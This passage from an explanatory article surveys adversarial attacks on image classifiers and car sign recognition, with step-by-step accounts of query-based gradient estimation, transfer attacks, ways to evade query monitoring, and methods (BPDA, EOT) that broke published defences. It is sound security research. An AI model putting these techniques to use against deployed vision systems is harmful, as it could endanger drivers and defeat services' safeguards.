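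They then filmed a poster and a pair of stickers, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. The group used only YOLO v2 to make the patterns, so the rows for Faster R-CNN show how well the patterns transfer to a different detector.

| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
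| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

This rebuts the claim that no pattern could fool a detector, at least for YOLO v2. The lower figures are harder to interpret, because Eykholt and colleagues give no rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way. Some frames show only part of the sign, and Faster R-CNN reported only detections with a confidence score of at least 80%, so it would presumably have missed an unaltered sign in some frames too. Each figure also comes from several seconds of video, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

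In a preliminary test of the opposite attack, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames.

Lu's own group had meanwhile found a way to fool detectors, which Lu, Sibai and Fabry published in December 2017 as *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the attacks that have hidden a sign from detectors in the physical world.

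### Two inches of tape

None of these tests used the software in a car that people could buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving.

The security company McAfee describes the better-known test in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Its researchers first repeated the stop-sign work on their own classifier, connected to a webcam. They then switched to speed-limit signs, because cars of the time did not brake automatically for stop signs. Four stickers designed in the laboratory and placed on a 35 mph sign made two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read it as 85 mph. Both cars used a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera.

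The researchers then removed stickers to find out how few they needed. A strip of black tape about two inches long, which lengthened the middle stroke of the 3, was enough. In these cars, the driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the limit the camera had read. When the driver did so after the camera misread the sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85.

MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 miles per hour, but according to McAfee, the testers braked well before the car reached the target speed.

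The tape is a borderline case of an adversarial image. Nobody computed its shape, although the search began with stickers designed to fool a classifier. Lengthening the middle of a 3 also makes it look more like an 8. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reports Mobileye's reply that a person could have misread the sign too. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the tape. Testing whether drivers at speed read the sign as 35 or 85 would settle the matter, but neither company did this.

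Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera, and the tape did not fool it, though McAfee calls this testing very limited.

### Thirty tests on four production cars

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from a different brand among the best-selling brands in the United States. They chose the three published sign-hiding attacks that had transferred to other machine-vision models in the physical world, including the 2018 version of RP2. None of the three groups behind the attacks had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the groups' advice.

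The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised their stickers on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

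Only two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three trials. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, one using RP2 and the other using a 2019 attack called *Seeing isn't Believing*. The other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the three original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

Each combination was run only three times, so the individual results are imprecise. Three successes out of three would not be surprising even if the attack worked only 40% of the time. The low overall rate is much more reliable because it is based on 90 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this assumes that every model from a brand behaves like the one they drove.

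A previous paper had reported fooling one unnamed commercial car with another of the three attacks. That attack failed on all four cars here, so success on one car is evidently weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

### Cars that remember a sign

While looking for the cause of the failures, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position. They placed a sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it.

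To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed all the way along the approach, because a single clear sighting is enough for the car to remember it. To make the car report a sign that doesn't exist, she only has to succeed once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates on the stretches, the chances of success for the whole approach are

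hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

faking: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

Suppose the camera can recognise a sign from 30 metres, the car travels at 15 metres per second, and it needs half a second to memorise a sign. The approach then consists of four half-second stretches. If the attack works 80% of the time on each, it hides a sign on only 41% of approaches, because it must work on all four stretches, but fakes one on 99.8%, because it needs to work on only one.

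Wang and colleagues applied this to outdoor measurements. When the attacker had full access to the detector, RP2 hid the stop sign in an average of 56.8% of frames, but in only 10.0% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. Its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. The attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* hid a sign from detectors they weren't made for on 12.4% of approaches and faked a sign on 64.2%.

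These estimates probably understate how often hiding the sign works. Multiplying the rates assumes that the stretches are independent, but the light and the stickers stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works on one stretch is more likely to work on the next. The measure also counts an attack as failed if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the last 10 metres in about three-quarters of a second, so if it first recognises the sign there, the driver may not be able to stop in time.

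Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks on the car-park roof. The one car that didn't keep signs in memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled did keep signs in memory. The stickers may have transferred badly to most of the cars' software. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and they can't say why one car's stop-sign recognition was so much easier to fool than the research models.

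A later test fits the prediction that fake signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes fake signs placed in front of cars from two leading brands, or off to the side. The researchers drove past each sign ten times on a sunny afternoon, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of runs the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. An attacker could also put up an ordinary copy of a sign, so a computed one is worth making only if people don't mistake it for a real sign.

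### From the dashboard to the road

In the tests by Wang's group and the 2025 test of fake signs, an attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show a symbol or showed one it shouldn't have. McAfee's test was the only one in which a misread sign changed how a production car moved, and the driver had to switch on the function that responded to signs. A wrong symbol could still mislead someone who relies on it.

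A missing stop sign need not make a self-driving car crash. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that the car would still detect cross traffic and brake. That article is about a newer attack using signs with written commands, which researchers had tried in simulation and on a miniature car. Maps could be another safeguard, and Fortune (2020) reported that manufacturers were adding speed limits from maps to their systems. But when Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition, 12 mentioned only the camera.

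Much of the research is still done in the laboratory. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which puts adversarial patches around the edge of a sign, used A4 prints much smaller than real signs, with the camera as close as half a metre. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 physical attacks on machine vision, giving "real-world data" as the test material for four and a driving simulator or game engine for five. The list is only a rough guide, because its entry for the stop-sign stickers gives two sets of sign pictures as the test material and leaves out the drive-by test.

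None of these studies or news reports describes anyone altering a sign to fool a car outside a test. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time", and its researcher Steve Povolny told Fortune that attackers were unlikely to try this before cars were truly autonomous. A real case might be hard to recognise, though, because the stickers on the stop sign were designed to look like ordinary vandalism.

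## The rifles labelled a helicopter: attacking a model through its answers

Wang and colleagues had to attack the four production cars without seeing their software. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, who also made the turtle, faced a similar problem with Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels any picture a customer uploads. They could see only the service's answers. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), they altered a photograph of rifles until the service no longer returned any gun label for it. Morris (2017), in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, reported that the service labelled the altered picture as probably a helicopter.

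The label "helicopter" was accidental, because the attack was untargeted. It lowered the highest score among all the labels that mean something like "gun". If the group had lowered only the score for "rifle", the service might have switched to "firearm", which would hardly be a mistake. The group shows the result for one picture and gives no success rate. They let each pixel value change by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 256-step scale, so the changes may be visible, though Morris calls them imperceptible.

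### Estimating a gradient from answers

The attack was still projected gradient descent (PGD), but with an estimate in place of the true gradient. The obvious way to get an estimate is to change one input at a time and see how the score moves. For a picture of Inception-v3's size, that takes two queries for each of 268,203 inputs, or 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas's group used a method called natural evolution strategies, which changes all the inputs at once:

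1. Draw a random noise pattern u, with one number for each input. The numbers average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.
2. Add a small multiple of the pattern, σu, to the picture x, send the result to the service and record the score F of the wanted label.
3. Subtract σu from x instead, and record the score again.
4. Divide the difference between the two scores by 2σ. This gives the slope of the score in the direction of u. Multiply the whole pattern by the slope.
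5. Repeat with new patterns and average the results.

With m pairs of queries, the estimate is

g = (1/m) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ) · uᵢ

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the wanted label has a probability of 0.20. The true gradient, which the attacker can't see, is 0.4 for the first pixel and −0.2 for the second. She sets σ to 0.1. For the noise pattern (1, 1), the two answers are 0.22 and 0.18, so the slope is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 and the weighted pattern is (0.2, 0.2). For the pattern (1, −1), the answers are 0.26 and 0.14, the slope is 0.6 and the weighted pattern is (0.6, −0.6). The two weighted patterns average to (0.4, −0.2), the true gradient.

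With real noise, the estimate is right only on average. If the gradient entries are a and b, the slope along a pattern (u₁, u₂) is a·u₁ + b·u₂. Multiplying this by u₁ gives a·u₁² + b·u₁·u₂. Over many draws, u₁² averages 1 and u₁·u₂ averages 0, so the product averages a.

The opposite pairs remove the part of the score that doesn't depend on the noise. If the attacker sent only the two pictures with noise added, she would weight the patterns by 0.22 / 0.1 = 2.2 and 0.26 / 0.1 = 2.6. The average would be (2.4, −0.2), because the original score of 0.20 inflates both weights. That error cancels over many random patterns, but each extra pattern requires more queries.

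The 2018 version of the work, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used 50 noisy copies of the picture, or 25 pairs, for each estimate. With so few noise patterns for 268,203 inputs, the estimate is very crude, and its sign is probably right for only slightly more than half of them. But a slight majority of that many inputs still moves the score, much as tiny aligned changes do in Goodfellow's linear argument, and the attack takes hundreds of steps.

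Each pair of answers from the classifier shows the attacker which way to change the image. Morris's comparison of the attack to guessing a password by brute force is misleading, because a wrong password gives no hint of how close it was.

### From a dog to a group of skiers

The group also wanted to choose which wrong label the classifier gave. Google Cloud Vision makes this difficult because it returns at most ten labels per picture, the scores don't behave like probabilities, and Google publishes no full list of labels. The service returned "skiing" and "ski" for a photograph of skiers, but not "dog", so the group had no dog score to raise.

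The solution was to start from a dog. In LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), the group describes gradually turning a picture of the target into the desired one while the target label stays in the output. The attack goes as follows:

1. Take a photograph that the service labels "dog".
2. Move every pixel value to within a wide budget of its value in the skiing photograph.
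3. Estimate the gradient of the dog score and change the picture to raise that score.
4. Narrow the budget a little. If "dog" drops off the list, go back and try a smaller change.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget is as small as planned.

For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.9 in the dog photograph and 0.2 in the skiing photograph, a budget of 0.5 lowers it to 0.7. Narrowing the budget to 0.3 lowers it to at most 0.5, and narrowing it to 0.1 lowers it to at most 0.3. By then, people see skiers in the picture.

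The service labelled the final picture "Dog" with a score of 91%. It also returned "Snow" at 84% and "Winter" at 67%, so the attack had added "Dog" without removing the labels for the wintry setting. A later paper, *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), estimates that one of the group's Google pictures took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries.

Some services return labels without scores. For these, Ilyas and colleagues add weak random noise to the current picture 50 times and count how often the classifier still returns the wanted label. If it does so 30 times, the picture gets a stand-in score of 0.6. The attack then estimates the gradient of this score and otherwise proceeds as it did with the dog. Each gradient estimate uses 50 noisy copies of the picture, and each copy now needs 50 queries of its own, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries.

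The group measured success rates on their own copy of Inception-v3, restricting what the attack could see. They chose a random wrong label for each picture and counted the attack as a success only if the model produced that label. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 256-step scale. They used 1,000 pictures for the first two rows of the table and 100 for the last.

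| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Some pictures took many more queries than the median. In the December 2017 version, the attack with access to all the probabilities had the same success rate but took 24,780 queries on average, more than twice the median reported in the later version.

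Making an image that also fools the model from different views takes far more queries. Ilyas and colleagues combined gradient estimation with Expectation over Transformation to make ten images designed to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Inception-v3 gave the target label in 95.7% of the rotated views, but each image took an average of 3.78 million queries. Making an adversarial turtle this way through a live service would presumably take even more.

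### One pixel out of 1,024

An attacker who sees scores can also search without estimating a gradient. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel of each picture, by any amount. Five numbers describe such a change, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour.

The search, called differential evolution, starts with 400 random candidates. In each of up to 100 rounds, it makes 400 new ones by combining the numbers of existing candidates. A new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the score closer to what the attacker wants. The method needs only the classifier's probabilities, and an average attack took between 12,400 and 25,600 queries, depending on the network.

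Most of the pictures came from CIFAR-10 and had only 1,024 pixels each (32 by 32). Among the original test pictures that each network had labelled correctly, the attack produced a wrong label for 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% on three networks. Attempts to produce one chosen label succeeded only 3.6% to 6.0% of the time. For comparison, Su and colleagues list success rates above 90% for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel.

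The better-known figures, 63.5% to 72.9%, come from a different version of CIFAR-10 that the website Kaggle distributed. It includes blurred and rotated pictures and some with random bad pixels, and Su and colleagues also kept pictures that the networks already misclassified. Random one-pixel changes alone succeeded on 15.6% to 49.7% of this set, which means many of the pictures must have been easy to get misclassified.

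On ImageNet, the group tested 150 pictures at 227 by 227 pixels against AlexNet. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of them, and AlexNet's average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%. The change to the pixel was large, averaging 123 to 158 steps per colour value on the 256-step scale, depending on the network.

Popular accounts leave most of this out. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Implications of Adversarial Attacks on AI Vision Systems* claims that changing one pixel "can throw these systems off completely", without mentioning the failures or the size of the pictures. Vice's *‘We Should Be Worried’ This Computer Thought a Turtle Was a Gun* says adversarial examples in general fool an AI with "a couple of pixels", though the article is about the turtle, whose makers had optimised its whole texture. Even the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*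 gives a success rate of 70.97% with 97.47% confidence, whereas Su and colleagues' later text gives 68.36% and 73.22% for the Kaggle pictures.

### Practising on a surrogate

The other route is transfer, in which the attacker builds or borrows a surrogate model, uses its gradients to make an adversarial input, and submits that input to the target model. Biggio's group had done this with PDF malware in 2013, using samples they had collected. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained their surrogate on data labelled by the target model.

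For a service that reads handwritten digits, they begin with about ten images of each digit and ask the service to label them. They train a small network on the answers, then make new images where the network's output changes fastest:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x))

Here F is the surrogate's output for the label the service gave x, and λ is the step size. The service labels the new images, the researchers retrain the surrogate on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The choice of images matters, because surrogates trained on random noise failed to learn from the service's answers. The number and type of layers in the surrogate made little difference.

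Papernot and colleagues tried this on models hosted by three companies. MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial images, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the same rates for Amazon and Google and reports that each attack used 800 labelled inputs.

These rates are less alarming than they look, because any wrong label counted and the researchers had trained the hosted models on data they uploaded themselves. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google service was the Cloud Prediction API, which the researchers had trained on small datasets such as handwritten digits. Google Cloud Vision was trained on a large collection of Google's own pictures and has thousands of labels, so copying it from a few hundred answers would be much harder.

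An attacker can avoid having to copy the target model by using ready-made ImageNet networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied whether adversarial images transfer between such large networks. They easily found untargeted images that transferred, but targeted images made with existing methods almost never kept their intended label on another network.

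To see why, suppose a model gives a picture scores of 4 for turtle, 2 for rifle and 1 for bagel, and an attack on a surrogate produces a perturbation that raises the surrogate's rifle score above the rest. On the model under attack, the same perturbation may lower turtle to 2, leave rifle at 2 and raise bagel to 3. This succeeds as an untargeted attack, because the model no longer answers "turtle", but fails as a targeted one, because the new answer is "bagel" rather than "rifle". The same changes will often make a picture look less like a turtle to two networks that have learned the same task, but with 1,000 labels, many others could score highest instead.

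To make transfer more likely, Liu's group optimised each image against several surrogates at once. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that an image that fools every model in a set is more likely to fool one outside it. A large share of targeted images now kept their target label when shown to another model, and images made without querying Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, fooled it too. But according to Ilyas and colleagues, only 18% of the targeted images transferred to Clarifai.

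The gap between the two kinds of attack remained in 2025. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) blame weak transfer on overfitting. An attack can exploit quirks of the surrogate, just as a network can memorise its training pictures and do badly on new ones. To counter this, they average the gradients at 20 points near the current picture before each step, which favours changes that don't depend on exact pixel values. The table compares attacks made with one surrogate and with three. Results are averaged over the same six networks, none of which was a surrogate in either case. The budget was 16 on the 256-step scale.

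| Surrogates | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81.6% | 9.6% |
| Three | 94.2% | 16.2% |

Niu and colleagues report higher averages for the three surrogates, 96.0% and 33.5%, but these include results on the surrogates themselves. On networks not used to create the attack, it failed to produce the chosen label about five times in six.

### Query limits and watching for repeats

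Cost is a weak obstacle to the query attacks. Ilyas and colleagues quote $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of Clarifai's services. At that rate, the median attack costs about $28 if the attacker sees all the probabilities, $119 if the attacker sees only the top one, and nearly $6,500 if the attacker sees no scores. Jessy Lin, one of the group, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Hacked Dog Pics Can Play Tricks on Computer Vision AI* that real-world attacks would previously have been "intractable or very costly".

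Limiting queries is more effective. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, the three attacks would take 12 days, 50 days and more than seven years. Withholding the scores therefore helps the defender a lot if the attacker has to rely on queries.

Papernot and colleagues also warn that many queries make an attacker easy to detect. Gradient estimation is an extreme case because it sends thousands of almost identical pictures. A service that compared each upload with the customer's recent ones should detect the attack. The attacker could spread her queries over many accounts or use stronger noise, though that makes the estimates less accurate. Ilyas's group did not test their attack against this kind of monitoring.

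The Inception-v3 tests needed very weak noise, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a brightness step. An ordinary image file would round most of that away. An attacker who has to upload such files therefore needs stronger noise, and the query counts for Inception-v3 may not hold exactly for a live service.

Later attacks on Google Cloud Vision needed far fewer queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attack designed to remove the service's top three labels. In one example, the attack replaced labels for camera equipment with labels for weapons. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines the two routes by using 20 surrogate models and a few queries to the service.

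| Year | What the attack had to do | Pictures | Success rate | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Produce a chosen label | 1 | Not measured | About 20,000 (later estimate) |
| 2019 | Remove the top three labels | 50 | 70% | Up to 5,000 |
| 2022 | Change the top label to any other | 100 | 91% | 2.9 on average |

This fall in queries is partly due to easier aims. An attack that only has to change the top label may replace it with a closely related label, which Ilyas's group had ruled out for the rifles. Still, three queries per picture look like ordinary use, and a daily limit or a check for repeats probably wouldn't stop them.

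Pure transfer sends the service nothing before the finished image, so the service has no earlier chance to detect the attack. Niu and colleagues submitted images made this way to the labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. On average, the services correctly labelled 60.3% of the clean pictures but only 15.6% of the altered ones. They were already wrong about roughly four in ten clean pictures, but the attack cut their correct answers by roughly three-quarters.

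## Nine defences tested in 2018, and what has held since

Query limits don't help against a white-box attacker, who already has the model. To stop such an attacker, the defender has to change the classifier or alter each picture before classifying it. The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations accepted nine papers that reported, without proof, that such defences resisted white-box attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked all nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, under the conditions in which each had reportedly worked.

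Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and his co-authors call obfuscated gradients. Like defensive distillation, these defences flattened or scrambled the slope that projected gradient descent (PGD) follows, but there were still mislabelled pictures within a few brightness steps of the original.

### Steps without a slope

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.68 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to a one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients "shattered". JPEG compression, which another of the papers proposed as a defence, has a similar effect.

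Their answer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture forward through the real defence, but carries the gradient back through a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. If the defence g returns almost the same picture it received, she can simply skip it on the way back:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at g(x)

For example, suppose the defence rounds brightness to the nearest tenth, and a pixel has brightness 0.52. The classifier receives 0.5, and the true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5, learns that a brighter pixel would help, and raises the pixel by 0.01 per step. The first three steps don't change the defence's output. Once the pixel passes 0.55, the defence outputs 0.6 and the classifier's scores change. The gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough to guide the attack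 over many steps.

The thermometer encoding paper reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's small pictures, and 80% when the network was also trained on adversarial images. BPDA cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding leaves 47%, so adding the encoding had lowered accuracy under attack. The network was trained on images from a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

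In the original tests, adversarial images made for another network cut the accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access to the network should never do worse than one without it. It is equally suspicious if one gradient step works better than many, if random guessing finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks miss, or if an attack that can change the image without limit sometimes fails.

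### Random resizing

Another defence randomly resizes the picture before classifying it. For Inception-v3, it picks a width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places the picture at a random position on a 331-pixel square. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The attacker knows the range but not which combination the defender will draw, so a gradient computed for one combination may be useless for the next.

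The designers tested an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations. Under that attack, the classifier still correctly labelled 32.8% of the pictures it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". But Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the method behind the turtle, doesn't need to try every combination, because it averages gradients over a fresh random sample at each step. The sample size needed for a useful average depends on how much the gradients differ, not on how many combinations exist.

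EOT cut the accuracy to 0.0% with changes of at most 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so luck doesn't explain the result.

The same method works when the randomness is inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units in every layer, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step, each computed with different units switched off, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Adding random noise to a picture also fails as a defence, because the attacker can average over the noise.

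### Cleaning the picture first

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, which has learned what ordinary pictures look like, to replace each incoming picture with a similar but more typical one. This takes many rounds of computation, each using the result of the last. Carrying a gradient back through them multiplies many factors together, so the gradient shrinks towards zero if the factors are below 1 and explodes if they are above 1. If each factor is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to less than a billionth of its size after 200 rounds.

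One remedy for the attacker is to search only among pictures that the cleaning step would leave unchanged. She writes the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only such pictures, and adjusts z, so she needs no gradient through the cleaning step. For PixelDefend, BPDA alone was enough, cutting accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN was the one partial success. An attack with BPDA succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits. Adversarial images exist among the pictures Defense-GAN's generator can produce, so a perfect version would have let them through unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly and fails to find them, which accidentally helps the defence.

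The table gives the accuracy that remained after the new attacks. In some of the papers, the defence was also combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detecting odd distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
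| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The researchers counted six defences as completely broken and one as partly broken. The detector in the third row, which its designers had not proposed as a full defence, missed high-confidence adversarial images even when the attack was not designed to evade it. Nobody could push the other two below their reported accuracy. For cascade adversarial training, that accuracy was only 15%, against changes half as large as those used for the other CIFAR-10 defences. Ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% against changes of that size, and was therefore the only one of the nine clearly worth using.

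### Training on the attack

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where J is the loss, y the true label and δ any perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the most damaging change to each picture. The outer minimum is the defender's, finding weights that keep even that damage small on average. Mądry's group solved the inner problem approximately with PGD:

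1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Attack each one with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, with their true labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then repeat with the next batch.

Adversarial training needs new attacks after each weight update, because the update changes which perturbations work. With ten PGD steps per attack, a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

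The leaderboard RobustBench compares such models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD and one that only queries the model. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to 8/255, or 8 brightness steps. Mądry's 2017 network scores 44.04%, less than two points below his group's own result with 20 steps of PGD, and few defences have lost so little to later attacks.

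A 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues led in April 2026, with 73.71%. It still ranked first in the list given in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Wu, Song and colleagues report a slightly higher figure from their own AutoAttack test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). On ImageNet, where the usual budget is half as large, the highest of these published scores is 71.0%, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

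| Test | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry's group, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Previous best that Wang's group lists | 78.9% | 59.6% |
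| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

This is real progress, but the best model still misclassifies a quarter of CIFAR-10's pictures when attacked, even though the task has only ten labels.

### More pictures, bigger networks

Most of the recent gain on CIFAR-10 came from generated training pictures. During adversarial training, a network tends to memorise how to resist attacks on its training pictures, and its resistance on new pictures eventually declines. Extra pictures delay that decline. When Wu and colleagues trained a network only on CIFAR-10's own pictures, it got 56.9% right under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine-tenths of the training pictures drawn from 50 million generated ones, it got 73.8%.

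Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated pictures and also estimated how far this approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, then fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

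They also showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that about a tenth of all the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8 brightness steps can apparently be enough to alter what people see. Such pictures are not adversarial in the usual sense, and we shouldn't expect a classifier to give them their original labels. The remaining gap is therefore closer to 15 percentage points than 25.

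On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off at the sizes they tried. Their largest network has about a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion pictures from the web. To save compute, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with very short attacks, then finished briefly with full-sized pictures and three PGD steps. Training entirely at full size and strength would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

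New designs have improved robustness less than increased scale has. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) trains a classifier on pictures from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. The classifier also learns to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each training picture. Adding this matching step raised accuracy under attack from 71.31% to 72.03% for their best CIFAR-10 network, and by 2.1 and 0.7 percentage points for two ImageNet networks. The gains are small, but accuracy on unaltered images also rose, which is unusual.

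### What adversarial training costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones. The trained models were less accurate on ordinary pictures than undefended networks of the same design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For more than half of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel had to use a closely related design for the comparison, but leaving these models out hardly changes the result. Part of the loss may arise because adversarially trained models stop using patterns that are useful on ordinary pictures but that a small change can reverse.

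Wu's network seems to lose accuracy on ordinary pictures too. It gets 95.76% of them right, while the best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5%. Wu's network does beat RobustBench's undefended model, which gets 94.78%, but that model is an older design trained without the generated pictures.

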